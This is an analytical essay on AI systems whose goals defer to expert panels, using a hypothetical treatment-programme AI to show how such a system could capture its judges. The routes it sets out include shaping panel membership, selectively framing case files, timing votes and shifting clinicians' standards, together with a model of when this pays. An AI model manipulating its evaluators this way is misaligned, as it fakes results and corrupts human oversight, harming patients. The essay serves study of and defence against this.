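# When an AI's goals defer to experts: the incentive to capture the experts, and how to guard against it

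## Why an AI's goals might defer to experts, and what capture means

An AI system that pursues a goal needs some definition of success, and for many goals nobody can write a good one. A designer who wants patients to become "healthy", or a chemical plant to stay "safe", knows roughly what the word covers but cannot list every case in advance. The designer can instead let the term mean whatever chosen experts judge it to mean. The part of the goal's definition that fixes whose judgments count, on what, when and under what conditions is called the deference clause. The experts or institution it names are the designated authority (or "the panel", when the body is small). The verdict is the judgment they issue on a case, after someone has combined the members' views.

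The weakness of this arrangement is that an AI that scores well whenever the experts approve of its results can raise its score by changing the experts instead of producing better results. Few people have written directly about this problem, but two neighbouring fields are relevant. Philosophers of language have worked out how a word's meaning can depend on experts, and economists have studied for decades how officials come to serve the firms they are supposed to judge.

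### How a word can depend on experts

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) that he could not tell an elm from a beech, and that his idea of each tree was exactly the same. Yet his word "elm" referred to elms and not to beeches, just as a botanist's does, and he would have been wrong to call a beech an elm. Something outside his head therefore had to make "elm" and "beech" refer to different trees.

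Putnam answered that speakers divide the work of language among themselves, as they divide other work. He compared a community to a factory in which some people's job is to wear gold rings, others' is to sell them, and others' is to tell whether a ring really is gold. Everyone who cares about gold needs the word, but hardly anyone needs to know the test, because they can ask someone who does when in doubt. He called this the division of linguistic labour, and hypothesised that every linguistic community has at least some words that depend on experts in this way. Some words, such as "chair", do not, but he thought the number that do grows as science does.

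Four years later Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, extended the point from words to thoughts. He imagines a man with many correct beliefs about his arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. The man also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, since arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and the man accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his leg. Now suppose that the man's life had gone exactly the same way, with the same body, the same sensations and the same words spoken and heard up to the moment he reports his fear, but that doctors and dictionaries around him had always used "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments that includes his. In that community he makes no mistake. Burge argues that he also has no beliefs about arthritis there, because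 neither he nor anyone who taught him the word has that notion. The content of his thoughts differs between the two cases, even though nothing inside him does, because the people around him use the word differently.

Philosophers still dispute how far experts fix meaning, as Ball's *Metasemantic Ethics* sets out. A designer does not have to wait for them to settle this, because a deference clause is a stipulation, whereas Putnam and Burge were describing how they thought language already works.

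### Why a designer would want this

Suppose a designer tries to define "recovered" without experts, as reporting no symptoms for thirty days. That definition would include a patient who stopped answering the telephone and another whose painkillers hide a worsening disease. The designer can add exceptions, but only for failures they think of. A clinician who looks at either file will see what has gone wrong, for much the same reason that the doctor in Burge's story could correct his patient. Deferring to clinicians therefore lets them judge cases the designer didn't foresee.

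Deferring to experts also lets the goal follow new knowledge. Putnam argued that "water" applied to the same stuff in 1750 as in 1950, although nobody in 1750 knew its chemical composition. Someone who took a lookalike liquid for water was mistaken, and later chemists could have shown it. A written definition of recovery reflects only what its writers knew when they wrote it. If researchers discover that a disease persists in people who feel well, a panel that reads the journals can start asking for the relevant test without anyone having to reprogram the AI.

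Both advantages arise because the content of the goal can change when the experts change. If an AI's goal term works like "arthritis" does for Burge's patient, a different set of experts gives the AI a different goal, with no change to its code. Ball illustrates the drawback with a story in which arthritis specialists secretly agree to extend the word to other diseases to increase their clinics' profits.

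People already ask panels to decide what contested terms mean when large sums depend on the answer. A recent example involves AI, though as the subject of the contract rather than as the party pursuing a goal. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019, and for years their agreements gave special weight to the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is hard to apply in a contract. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, collected the attempts to make the definition more precise. According to documents that the news site The Information reported in December 2024, the companies had agreed that AGI would count as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors,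 about $100 billion. An accountant could estimate that figure, but it is only loosely connected to general intelligence, since a narrow product that sold extremely well might reach it.

In October 2025 the companies turned to experts instead. OpenAI (2025), in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI that OpenAI made. The agreement to share revenue would last until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods would last until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products ran through 2032 whatever the panel decided. At least on these terms, OpenAI stood to gain if the panel verified AGI and Microsoft stood to lose, though Microsoft's holding of roughly 27 percent in OpenAI would have offset some of its loss. OpenAI did not explain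 in the announcement who would choose the panel's members or what evidence they would see.

The arrangement lasted six months. Under the new terms of April 2026, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from this wording that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. The companies could replace a judgment with a date because they only needed to know when payments would stop, but a designer who wants patients to get better can't do that.

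Training AI models can involve a looser form of deference. Developers sometimes score a model's answers against rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain, and may ask professionals such as doctors to write them. Training then partly rewards what those professionals consider a good answer, although they usually give their views in advance rather than judging each case.

### What capture means

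When something valuable depends on an official judgment, the people affected have a reason to influence that judgment. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. An industry can use the state's power to coerce, which no firm has, to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes for its products, or fix prices. Stigler noted that the American regulator of air travel had not allowed one new trunk airline since it was created in 1938. Firms tend to win these contests because each has a great deal at stake, while the many people who bear the cost each lose too little to follow the matter closely.

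Stigler's thesis became the standard reference for "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in their chapter on *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he did not use the phrase in the article. They also think he overclaimed. One of his main pieces of evidence was a statistical analysis of American states in the 1930s, in which states with short average railway hauls had stricter weight limits on lorries. Stigler took this as a sign of railway influence, since lorries competed with trains mainly over short distances. But the pattern also fits regulation in the public interest, because states with long hauls may have had fewer people, and heavy lorries do less harm on emptier roads.

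That ambiguity led Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, to a stricter definition. They say capture has occurred when regulation is repeatedly turned from the public interest towards the interest of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should therefore give an account of the public interest that others can challenge, and show that policy moved away from it, that the industry intended this, and that the industry did enough to have plausibly caused it. Showing that the industry benefited is not enough. Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Weak capture reduces the good that a regulator does, while under strong capture the public would be better off with no regulator, or with a completely new one. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common, and the case studies in their volume,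 most of them American, found no agency under complete control.

Bribes and promises of a well-paid job are the familiar means of capture, but an agency can also be captured by giving it too much information. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described how the rules of American administration encourage interested parties to submit too much, because neither Congress nor the courts make anyone filter it. An agency that must consider every submission can be overwhelmed by technical material, most of it from the firms with the most at stake. Even honest staff may then decide as those firms would like, because they lack the time or skill to check what they have received.

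The third kind concerns outlook. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) asked why American bank regulators had so often sided with the banks before 2007, and doubted that money fully explained it. He used the term cultural capture for influence that works through shared and mostly unspoken assumptions about the world. He argued that regulators are more likely to adopt a view if it comes from people they regard as their own kind, people of higher status, or people in their social circle. When staff of the new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution in 2010, an executive introduced himself to a man he took for one of the visitors. The man replied, "No, I'm one of you," although he worked for the bank's regulator.

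Kwak draws partly on laboratory work, in which people favour members of their own group even when an experimenter has formed the groups at random. It is much harder to establish whether the same forces decided real banking policy. He concedes that proof will usually be impossible, since a regulator who has absorbed the industry's view can always give respectable reasons for it, and some of those reasons may be right. He adds that cultural capture will not always meet the strict definition of capture.

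For an AI with a deference clause, the looser notion of capture is more useful. In this sense, an authority is captured when its judgments come to serve a party with a stake in them, whether through reward, control of information or shared outlook, even if nobody acted in bad faith. Requiring intent makes sense for scholars deciding whether to accuse an industry. But a designer would want to know if a judgment of "recovered" had stopped meaning recovered, even if the AI had drifted into flattering its judges without anything like a plan. This use of the term is an analogy, because the evidence on capture concerns firms and officials. An AI doesn't share a social circle with its regulators, though it may write most of what they read.

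Capture is closely related to the Goodhart effect, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, in which a measure stops reflecting what it used to measure once someone optimises for it. For instance, a hospital under pressure to cut waiting times can start counting later and leave patients waiting as long as before.

### A panel of nine

Suppose an AI runs a treatment programme. It assigns patients to therapies, books their appointments, adjusts their doses and keeps their records. Its goal is to maximise the number of patients who have "recovered", and under the deference clause, a panel of nine clinicians decides which patients count as recovered. They read each file, sometimes examine the patient, and vote. For now, assume a verdict takes five votes.

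The AI can raise its score mostly in ways the designer hoped for. Better treatment produces healthier patients, and the clinicians vote yes. But because the score is based on their votes, anything else that makes the five clinicians more likely to vote yes raises it too. An AI has an incentive to influence the experts when changing their judgments would raise its score. It may not act on that incentive, either because it lacks the means or because treating patients is an easier way to get votes.

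The AI can influence the panel in four ways. The first is through membership. If the AI helps draw up the list of candidates, or if its scheduling happens to wear out the strictest members until they resign, the panel becomes more lenient even though no clinician has changed their mind. The second, slower way is through training. Clinicians bring a standard of recovery to the panel, and a large programme may well supply the teaching cases, placements and published results from which future members learn that standard.

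Information is the route closest to the AI's daily work, because the AI keeps the records. Without writing anything false, it can choose which test results come first in the summary, how long the file is, and whether the panel sees a patient in a good week or a bad one. The last of the four routes is consensus, the way nine opinions become one verdict. If four members are already convinced, the AI needs only one more vote, which it might get by letting a hesitant clinician learn what the others think before voting.

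## Deciding whether the experts' verdict is the goal or evidence about it

Once a designer has decided that nine clinicians will say which patients have recovered, the AI still needs a target. Under constitutive deference, it aims at the verdict itself, so a patient has recovered because the panel says so. Under evidential deference, it aims at recovery, a fact about the patient that holds whatever the panel thinks, and treats each verdict as evidence about that fact. The two targets mostly coincide while the panel is honest and well informed, but they diverge once the AI can affect the panel. Until then, a designer might run the programme for months without noticing which target the goal contained.

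### Final rulings and infallible ones

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a game to draw this distinction in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he argued against the view that the law is simply whatever the courts say it is. He observes that players of many games keep score without an official and usually agree. Suppose they then appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. A player's own tally no longer affects the result, so in one sense the score is now what the scorer says it is. But the scoring rule has not changed, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. A drunken scorer who records a run when the batsman never moved has made a mistake, even though the run stands.

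Hart then imagines a different game, "scorer's discretion", whose only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. The scorer cannot make a mistake, because there is no other rule to misapply. A player who calls out the score can only predict what the scorer will say, whereas in cricket the player would be unofficially applying the same rule as the scorer.

An AI under constitutive deference is in the position of that second player. Whether a patient is well matters to its goal only if it helps the AI predict or produce five yes votes. Under evidential deference, the AI and the panel are both trying to determine whether the patient is well, and the panel can be wrong.

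Good instructions to the clinicians help, but they don't fully solve this problem. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* (Shiner, 2011) discusses an example from Hart's critic Ronald Dworkin, in which a lieutenant tells a sergeant to take the five most experienced men on patrol. The sergeant has to use judgment, but he can choose badly. If the lieutenant instead tells him to pick any five men he likes, nothing in the order makes one choice worse than another. Dworkin thought that Hart's judges had this second kind of freedom whenever the rules ran out. Shiner replies that they never do, because even in a hard case a court has to reason from earlier decisions. A designer can likewise give the panel a standard of recovery to apply and ask for reasons.

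But that only settles what the clinicians are doing. If the AI's score is the number of yes votes, its goal is their verdict, even if they are conscientiously applying a standard. It will still score for any yes vote it obtains by means other than meeting that standard.

Hart also thought that one game could gradually become the other. A scoring rule has a core of settled meaning, which the scorer must follow, and an uncertain edge where the scorer has to choose. A few plainly wrong rulings do not stop a match from being cricket, but if they become frequent and the players keep accepting them, at some point the players are playing a new game, even if nobody announces it. The same could happen to a panel that slowly grows lenient while everyone keeps accepting its verdicts. Hart added that the possibility of judges someday combining to ignore the law doesn't show that they are unconstrained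 now. Likewise, a panel that an AI could capture may still be applying a real standard today.

Borderline cases make it hard for a designer to treat the experts' verdict purely as evidence. A patient with clear scans, normal strength and no symptoms for two years has recovered on any reasonable view, and a panel that denied it would be wrong. But if a patient with clear scans still tires by mid-afternoon, there may be no fact for the panel to find. The clinicians have to decide how much tiredness is compatible with recovery, and their decision partly determines whether the patient has recovered. Under most deference clauses, the verdict will therefore be evidence in clear cases but will help determine the answer in borderline ones.

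### What happens to the meaning when someone sways the experts

Suppose the AI has swayed the panel, and the five clinicians on it now apply "recovered" to patients they would once have sent back for treatment. Whether those patients count as recovered under the AI's goal depends on what gives the experts their authority over the word. Ball examines that question for ordinary language with his story of the arthritis specialists, which he calls the Meaning-fixing Conspiracy. The specialists secretly extend "arthritis" to diseases of the bones and muscles. When patients notice the change, the specialists falsely tell them that researchers have discovered a common cause, and the patients defer as they always have.

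Ball separates two ways the plot could work. It has constitutive success if the doctors' usage partly determines what the patients' word means, so that changing the usage changes the meaning. It has causal success if the doctors change how everyone else is disposed to use the word, and those dispositions then give it its meaning. Ball thinks that after some decades, when the new usage is in every textbook and dictionary and the plot is forgotten, even philosophers who give experts no special role would agree that "arthritis" covers muscle disease.

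For the treatment programme, constitutive success is quicker because the AI has to influence only five clinicians. For causal success, it would have to influence a whole profession through teaching and published research, perhaps over a generation. But causal success is harder to prevent through drafting. If the goal left out the panel and were defined as recovery "as doctors understand it", its content would still change when doctors' understanding did.

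Philosophers who accept constitutive success disagree about who counts as an expert, and Ball sorts their possible answers into three families. These answers compete as theories of language, and he doubts that intuitions about cases will decide between them. A designer can instead read them as three clauses that one might write. Ball notes that people can stipulate what a word means in a legal document, even that "cat" means "dog".

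On what Ball calls power metasemantics (metasemantics is the study of what gives words their meanings), an expert is anyone whose testimony others accept. The conspiracy succeeds at once, because the patients believe their doctors. Under a clause based on this model, every verdict of a swayed panel would stand as long as people went on accepting it. And if experts are whoever can convince people, an AI that persuades patients and doctors directly has become the expert, and could settle the meaning of its own goal without influencing the panel. Ball does not discuss this consequence.

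Virtue metasemantics also requires an expert to be in a good epistemic position, such as knowing about arthritis or understanding it, and to fix the meaning by exercising that knowledge. The conspirators do know about arthritis, but they act from a desire for profit, so their decree seems not to count. A clause based on this model would void a verdict that the AI had bought. But Ball points out that once the doctors have stipulated the new meaning among themselves, they know that "arthritis", as they use it, can occur in muscle, so they are speaking from knowledge. He suggests closing this gap by requiring understanding or practical skill as well as knowledge of facts.

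For an AI, the larger gap is in the information the experts receive. Clinicians who reason carefully and skilfully from a file the AI has selected would still pass a test of their competence. Ball describes a related case in which scientists do sound research in good faith, but report their results in a way that applies the word "arthritis" more broadly. Without knowing it, they have leaned towards the wording that profits arthritis clinics. He finds it plausible that the word's meaning changes anyway.

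The remaining family of theories bases experts' authority on consent. Experts are those who can obtain the agreement of the people who use the word, and agreement obtained by deception, threats or manipulation doesn't count, much as a fraud victim hasn't really consented to the transfer he authorised. A clause on this model could say that the designer defers to the panel on the understanding that nobody with a stake has secretly influenced it. This comes closest to what most designers would want, and it covers cases in which the clinicians are blameless. But people rarely consent to anything so specific. Ball imagines a woman who believes that mushrooms are plants, would accept correction from a biologist, and dies without ever discussing it. Most philosophers would say that she used "plant" in the usual sense, yet she never agreed to anything. To cover her, the theory has to appeal to what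 she would have agreed to, and people might agree to different experts in different circumstances. A designer faces the same problem with any influence they didn't foresee when writing the clause.

A clause that voids every verdict reached under outside pressure would go too far. In another of Ball's cases, based on events around 1970, gay rights activists use protest, disruption and intimidation until American psychologists adopt a definition of "mental disorder" that no longer includes homosexuality. The activists had a stake in the verdict, and Ball thinks they were in the right. If patients protested that the clinicians were ignoring chronic pain, and the panel raised its standard as a result, its verdicts would presumably improve. So a clause needs a way to tell whether the pressure drew attention to something true about patients, and neither power nor consent provides one.

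### Saying who the experts are

Some philosophers think the idea of meaning by deference is a mistake. In *Reference without Deference*, Cappelen and Deutsch argue that speakers can share a meaning without deferring to anyone, and that readers have wrongly credited Putnam and Burge with the opposite view. They accept what they call epistemic deference, which is roughly giving high credence to what experts tell you about a subject, but reject semantic deference, which is roughly wanting your word to refer to whatever the experts refer to when they use it.

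In one of their counterexamples, a man who takes religious gurus for the authorities on arthritis, and defers to them, still means arthritis by the word. So does a rebel who thinks expertise is a tool of oppression and defers to nobody. There are no experts on tallness, yet people talk about it without difficulty. One of the two philosophers was once on a flight with all the world's experts on quotation. If the plane had crashed, people would still have used "quotation" to mean quotation. Wanting to defer to someone is also not enough to give a word that person's meaning. If Bob uses "dog" to mean cat, Max cannot make his word "dog" mean cat just by intending to follow Bob.

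They also doubt that anyone can say who the relevant experts are. The experts can't simply be the people who know most about the disease, because many of them speak only Mandarin and have never used the English word "arthritis". A linguist who specialises in the word may know nothing about joints. Even a leading researcher who speaks English might use the word loosely. Requiring the experts to use the word correctly would help, but the definition would then assume a standard of correctness, so the experts' usage could not be what makes a use correct.

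A designer can still stipulate deference. Courts are a precedent, because their authority over legal terms doesn't depend on knowing more than other people. Engelhardt (2019), in *Ideal DoLLs as Ideology*, discusses *Nix v. Hedden*, in which the US Supreme Court held in 1893 that tomatoes were vegetables for import tax, although botanists class them as fruits. He asks what would have happened if far better-informed scholars had argued the other way, or if lobbyists had bribed the Justices and everyone had found the judgment unconvincing. Customs officers would still have taxed tomatoes as vegetables. This kind of deference attaches to the office, so it continues even when the people holding the office have been captured. That suits a tax system, which mainly needs an answer, but it is a poor property in a goal that an AI will pursue by any means that raise its score.

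If Cappelen and Deutsch are right, the designer benefits too, because the word "recovered" would already have a meaning that does not depend on the panel. Evidential deference needs such a meaning, since a verdict can only be evidence of something other than itself. If all nine clinicians on the panel died, an AI under constitutive deference would have no goal left, or only whatever goal the drafting happened to imply. Under evidential deference, the AI would keep its goal but lose its best source of information about it.

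Their puzzle about identifying experts does apply to drafting the clause. A clause that defers to "those who know most about the disease" may pick researchers who have never had to decide whether a patient can go home. One that defers to "those whom the public regards as experts" would include the gurus, and would reward an AI for making gurus popular. A clause that defers to "those who judge recovery correctly" is circular if their judgments also define correctness. It makes sense only if the designer has an independent test of correctness, in which case the experts' verdict is treated as evidence about recovery.

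### LIBOR

For several decades, much of the world's lending depended on the London Inter-Bank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, a set of daily benchmarks for the average cost at which large banks could borrow from each other without security. A panel defined these benchmarks, and according to HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012), contracts worth at least $300 trillion referred to them. A company with a floating-rate loan might pay LIBOR plus two percent, and for that contract the published number was the rate, whether or not it matched what banks were paying.

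The UK Supreme Court's *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* outlines the procedure. Each bank on the panel submitted the rate at which it could borrow at a specified time, and the administrator discarded the highest and lowest submissions and averaged the rest. *The LIBOR Scandal* (2013) records that the panels ranged from six banks for the Danish krone to eighteen for the US dollar. With eighteen banks, the administrator discarded the four highest and four lowest submissions and averaged the other ten.

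Trimming limits one dishonest member's influence but does not eliminate it. Suppose eighteen banks' submissions are spaced one hundredth of a percentage point apart. The bank with the highest figure that still counts, fifth from the top, now submits a figure below everyone else's. The administrator discards it, but the figure that had been fourth from the bottom now enters the average, and the published rate falls by a hundredth of a point. An even lower submission would not move the rate any further. But on contracts worth $10 billion, a hundredth of a point over three months comes to $250,000.

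The panel's members had a stake in the result. Some traders asked submitters at their own and other banks for figures that suited the traders' positions. During the financial crisis, some banks also submitted low figures because a high one would have suggested that other banks thought them a poor risk. HM Treasury commissioned its review after regulators announced findings against Barclays in June 2012.

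The criminal cases that followed depended on what a submission was. Tom Hayes, a trader, was sentenced to fourteen years, reduced to eleven on appeal. He and another trader, Carlo Palombo, admitted trying to steer submitters towards figures that would help their trades, but said they had only sought figures within the range a submitter could honestly give, according to a summary of the defence by the law firm HSF Kramer. The judge at Hayes's trial told jurors that a submission could not legally be genuine if trading advantage had played any part in it. In July 2025 the Supreme Court quashed both convictions, though it did not find that the two men had been honest. Jenner & Block's *UK Supreme Court Decision in R v Hayes/Palombo* quotes Lord Leggatt's holding that the rate was "a matter of subjective opinion rather than empirical fact". Juries should have decided whether submitters really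 held the opinions they stated, but the judges had taken that question away from them.

An expert who faces an uncertain question often has several answers he could give in good conscience, so an AI could nudge him from one to another without making him lie. It could gain a good deal by moving a panel of clinicians from an honest no to an honest yes on borderline patients. An audit that looked only for insincere votes would miss all of this influence.

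HM Treasury's review recommended in 2012 that Britain repair LIBOR instead of replacing it. Banks would use records of actual transactions to support their submissions. The administrator would stop publishing rates for currencies and loan periods with too few transactions to check against. It would also withhold each bank's figures for three months, to make manipulation harder and reduce the temptation to look creditworthy. In this report's terms, the review was trying to make the submissions evidential again, by having them checked against something outside the panel. It also found no noticeable decline in LIBOR's use since the revelations. Too many contracts named the published rate for anyone to drop it quickly, and any constitutive definition that other systems come to rely on could become just as hard to drop.

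The repairs to LIBOR did not last. The panels stopped submitting for most currencies at the end of 2021, and for the main dollar rates in June 2023. The usual dollar replacement, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, is based on overnight loans that have been made against US government bonds, so a bank can move it only by trading real money at a bad price. But because these loans are secured, the rate reflects almost none of the risk that a bank will fail, which LIBOR was partly meant to measure.

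A hospital could likewise score the AI on readmissions or deaths within a year instead of on the panel's verdict. Those measures are hard to fake and worth recording, but they would miss a patient who stays out of hospital but never gets out of bed, and the hospital has a panel because of patients like that.

### Treating the verdict as evidence

AI researchers have studied evidential deference mainly through models now called assistance games. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues set out the basic design in 2016, under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a machine both pursue the person's objective, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts by assigning a probability to each possible objective. It observes what the person does or says and raises the probability of the objectives that would make that behaviour likely. Then it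 takes the action that does best on average across the possible objectives, weighted by their probabilities.

In the treatment programme, the AI would be uncertain about what counts as recovery and which patients have recovered. A yes vote would be evidence about both. The strength of that evidence depends on how the panel behaves, and a worked example shows why a verdict loses its value as evidence once the AI has caused it.

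Suppose 60 of 100 patients have recovered. An honest panel of clinicians says yes to 90 percent of the recovered patients and, by mistake, to 20 percent of the others. That makes 54 correct yes verdicts and 8 wrong ones, so a patient with a yes has about an 87 percent chance of having recovered, up from 60 percent. If the AI starts to flatter the clinicians, and they say yes to 95 percent of the recovered patients and 60 percent of the others, that chance falls to about 70 percent. If the AI wins them over completely, so that they approve 98 percent of patients whatever their condition, the chance is 60 percent, the same as before the verdict.

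The panel's approval is evidence of recovery only to the extent that the panel is more likely to approve a recovered patient than an unrecovered one. The honest panel is 4.5 times as likely to approve a recovered patient, while the captured panel is equally likely to approve either. So an AI gains nothing by arranging a yes if its goal is recovery and its model of the panel includes its own effect on the votes. It also loses the ability to learn from the panel which treatments work. Under constitutive deference, where the verdict itself is the goal, capturing the panel would have raised the AI's score from 62 to 98.

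The condition about the AI's model matters most here. Suppose the AI finds that patients with longer case summaries get more yes votes. Perhaps the staff write more about patients who are doing well, or perhaps long summaries wear clinicians down. The votes alone fit both explanations, so the AI needs other information to tell them apart, such as a follow-up examination a year later or a batch of files it did not write. But if its designers have built in the assumption that, however long the summary, the panel is right 90 percent of the time about recovered patients and 80 percent of the time about the others, the AI cannot consider the second explanation. It would conclude that long summaries are good for people, and write more of them. Under this model, evidential deference gives the AI the same incentive as constitutive deference, because any yes counts as good news however it came about.

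A wrong model can also fail in the opposite direction, by leading an AI that treats verdicts as evidence to discount good evidence. If a drug company has captured the clinicians, the AI should discount their verdicts, which gives it an advantage over an AI that must accept whatever they say. But an AI that mistook honest clinicians for overcautious ones would also discount their verdicts, and would go on discharging patients over their objections. The objections would not correct it, because it would interpret them as more overcaution. In assistance games, the machine has a reason to accept correction because it is uncertain about the objective, and that reason weakens as it becomes more confident. Constitutive deference avoids this problem, because an AI whose goal is the panel's approval has every reason to take a no seriously, though perhaps only as an obstacle to getting that approval.

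So each kind of deference guards against a failure that the other permits. Treating the verdict as evidence looks better when recovery leaves traces that someone can check later without the AI's help. If there is nothing to check a verdict against, the designer has little basis for modeling the panel. The designer may then do better to make the verdict itself the goal and focus on protecting the clinicians, or on designs that remove the incentive to influence them.

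### Whose judgments, and from when

Whichever version the designer chooses, they have to specify in the clause whether it refers to nine particular people or whoever holds nine posts, and to their judgments today or when a case comes up. If the clinicians give their judgments before the AI starts work, by ruling on sample cases or writing down a standard, specifying the people or the posts selects the same nine clinicians, so there are three possible arrangements instead of four.

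| Arrangement | Membership | Training | Information | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments recorded before the AI starts | Closed | Closed | Mostly closed, though the AI can make new cases resemble approved ones | Closed |
| Named people, judging each case as it arises | No new members, but departures still matter | Mostly closed | Open | Open |
| Whoever holds the post, judging each case as it arises | Open | Open | Open | Open |

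Recorded judgments are the safest because the AI cannot influence judgments that have already been made. But relying on them also removes much of the reason for deferring to experts, since the clinicians can't rule on cases that nobody imagined or learn from later research.

Naming people keeps their judgment available for new cases and stops the AI from helping to choose their successors. But it gives the AI nine known individuals to study for as long as they serve. If a majority of the remaining members can decide a case, the AI also gains when a strict member resigns. A clause that names people should therefore specify how many votes a verdict needs and what happens when too few members remain to reach that number.

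Defining the experts by the posts they hold solves the problem of succession. Hart describes a court this way, as rules that give authority to "a changing succession of individuals". But the AI can then gain by influencing who is appointed and how future clinicians learn what recovery is.

Waiting longer for the verdict has a similar mix of effects. A panel that rules after five years can see who relapsed, which makes its verdict better evidence, but the AI has had five years to influence the panel. Ball mentions that some philosophers think later usage can settle what a word meant all along. On that view, successful conspirators might make it true that "arthritis" had always covered muscle disease. A clause that defers to the panel's eventual judgment has a similar effect, since capturing the panel in year five would turn the failures of year one into successes.

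One compromise is to have future office-holders judge each case by a standard written by today's panel and give reasons for any departure from it. They could still rule on unforeseen cases, and comparing their verdicts with the standard would reveal any drift. However, the AI could still influence how they interpret the standard.

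## Working out when the AI gains by influencing the experts

If a clause has living clinicians judge new cases, the AI can raise its score by influencing them. Whether this is worth the effort depends on how hard swaying a clinician is compared with healing a patient. A small model illustrates the trade-off.

### The panel example in numbers

Suppose the AI that runs the treatment programme has 100 units of effort to divide between treating patients and influencing the panel. Each unit of treatment produces two real recoveries, which the panel recognises. If the AI instead uses m units to influence the panel, for instance by polishing files or lobbying hesitant members, the panel counts k√m patients who are still ill as recovered, where k measures how persuasive the AI is. We use a square root because the AI will start with the cases where the panel is easiest to persuade, so returns diminish.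 Four times the effort only doubles the number of false recoveries.

The AI's score is the number of patients the panel counts:

score = 2(100 − m) + k√m

Once the AI has put m units of effort into the panel, a little more adds false recoveries at a rate of k/(2√m) per unit and loses real ones at a rate of two per unit. The AI does best by shifting effort to the panel until the two rates are equal, which happens when √m = k/4, or m = k²/16. With k = 10, the first unit of effort on the panel produces ten false recoveries, but after 6.25 units the rate has fallen to two and the AI stops. With k = 40, the formula gives m = 100, which is all of the AI's effort.

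| Persuasiveness (k) | Effort on the panel | Real recoveries | False recoveries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 10 | 6.25 | 187.5 | 25 | 212.5 |
| 20 | 25 | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| 40 | 100 | 0 | 400 | 400 |

Spending on influence grows with the square of persuasiveness, so an AI twice as persuasive spends four times as much on influencing the panel. This makes small trials misleading. A hospital that tried an AI with k = 10 would see its score rise by about 6 percent and might attribute the rise to better treatment, although it had lost about 6 percent of its real recoveries. If it then switched to a model four times as persuasive, the score would nearly double and no patient would recover. Up to that level of persuasiveness, the score exceeds 200 by exactly the number of real recoveries the AI has given up.

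The effectiveness of treatment matters as much as persuasiveness. If a unit of treatment produces r recoveries instead of two, the AI does best by putting (k/2r)² units into the panel, so halving r has the same effect as doubling k. With k = 10, the AI would put in 6.25 units if each unit of treatment produced two recoveries, but 25 if it produced only one. The designer should therefore worry most about diseases that respond poorly to treatment. For some of these, such as chronic pain, clinicians may also find recovery hardest to judge.

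The model leaves out a good deal, including the groundwork that influence may need. Because of the square root, the AI always gains by putting at least a little effort into influencing the panel, however small k is. At k = 10, influence adds 12.5 to the score, which the AI could also get from 6.25 units of treatment. If learning the clinicians' habits took more than 6.25 units before the AI could sway anyone, it would do better to leave them alone. At k = 20, the groundwork would have to take more than 25 units to deter it.

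It also leaves out detection and penalties. Suppose auditors catch one false recovery in ten, cancel its point and deduct four more. A false recovery is then worth half a point on average, so an AI with k = 20 behaves as if k were 10, and its spending on the panel falls from 25 units to 6.25. Because spending rises with the square of k, halving k cuts spending by three quarters, so even a modest audit helps a lot. But this assumes that the AI cannot persuade the auditors too, or steer towards the false recoveries they are least likely to catch.

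Persuasion has limits as well. To reach 400 false recoveries, the AI needs 400 sick patients and clinicians who don't become suspicious when so many of those patients are visibly ill.

### How long influence lasts

The model covers a single round, but a clinician persuaded to adopt a lenient standard may keep it for years. Suppose that influence lasts, that k is 10, and that the AI gets 100 units in each of four rounds. The AI then does best by spending all 100 units in the first round on influencing the panel and treating patients in the other three. Compared with using no influence, this raises its total score from 800 to 1,000 but reduces real recoveries from 800 to 600. In a single round, the same AI would spend only 6.25 units on the panel.

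*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for an AI that serves one person and scores each moment by that person's preferences at the time. In its simplified setting, the AI can move the person from one set of preferences to another, and the person never moves back. If the long-run average score is higher after the change than it could ever be before, an AI that plans far enough ahead will make the change. In one example, a system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Showing him the first conspiracy lowers the system's score by 100 points, because he hates it, and each one after that raises it by 100, because he has come to like them. The system's total score is positive from the third step onwards.

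Making the AI short-sighted would not remove every incentive to influence the experts, because some influence benefits the AI at once and does its damage later. In another of their examples, clickbait gets attention today but loses users' trust, so a system would choose it only if it considered nothing beyond the next click. A case file that overstates a patient's progress could work the same way if the patient relapses a month later and the clinicians start to distrust the AI's files. An AI scored over a year would have a reason to avoid this, but it would also have time to change the clinicians' standards.

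### Tracing the paths to the score

In the model, the designer already knows that effort directed at the panel can affect the score. In a real programme, the designer has to find out how it could do so. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) provides a method that uses causal influence diagrams. The designer draws one node for the AI's decision, one for its score, and others for the variables between them, then adds an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The arrows may not form a loop.

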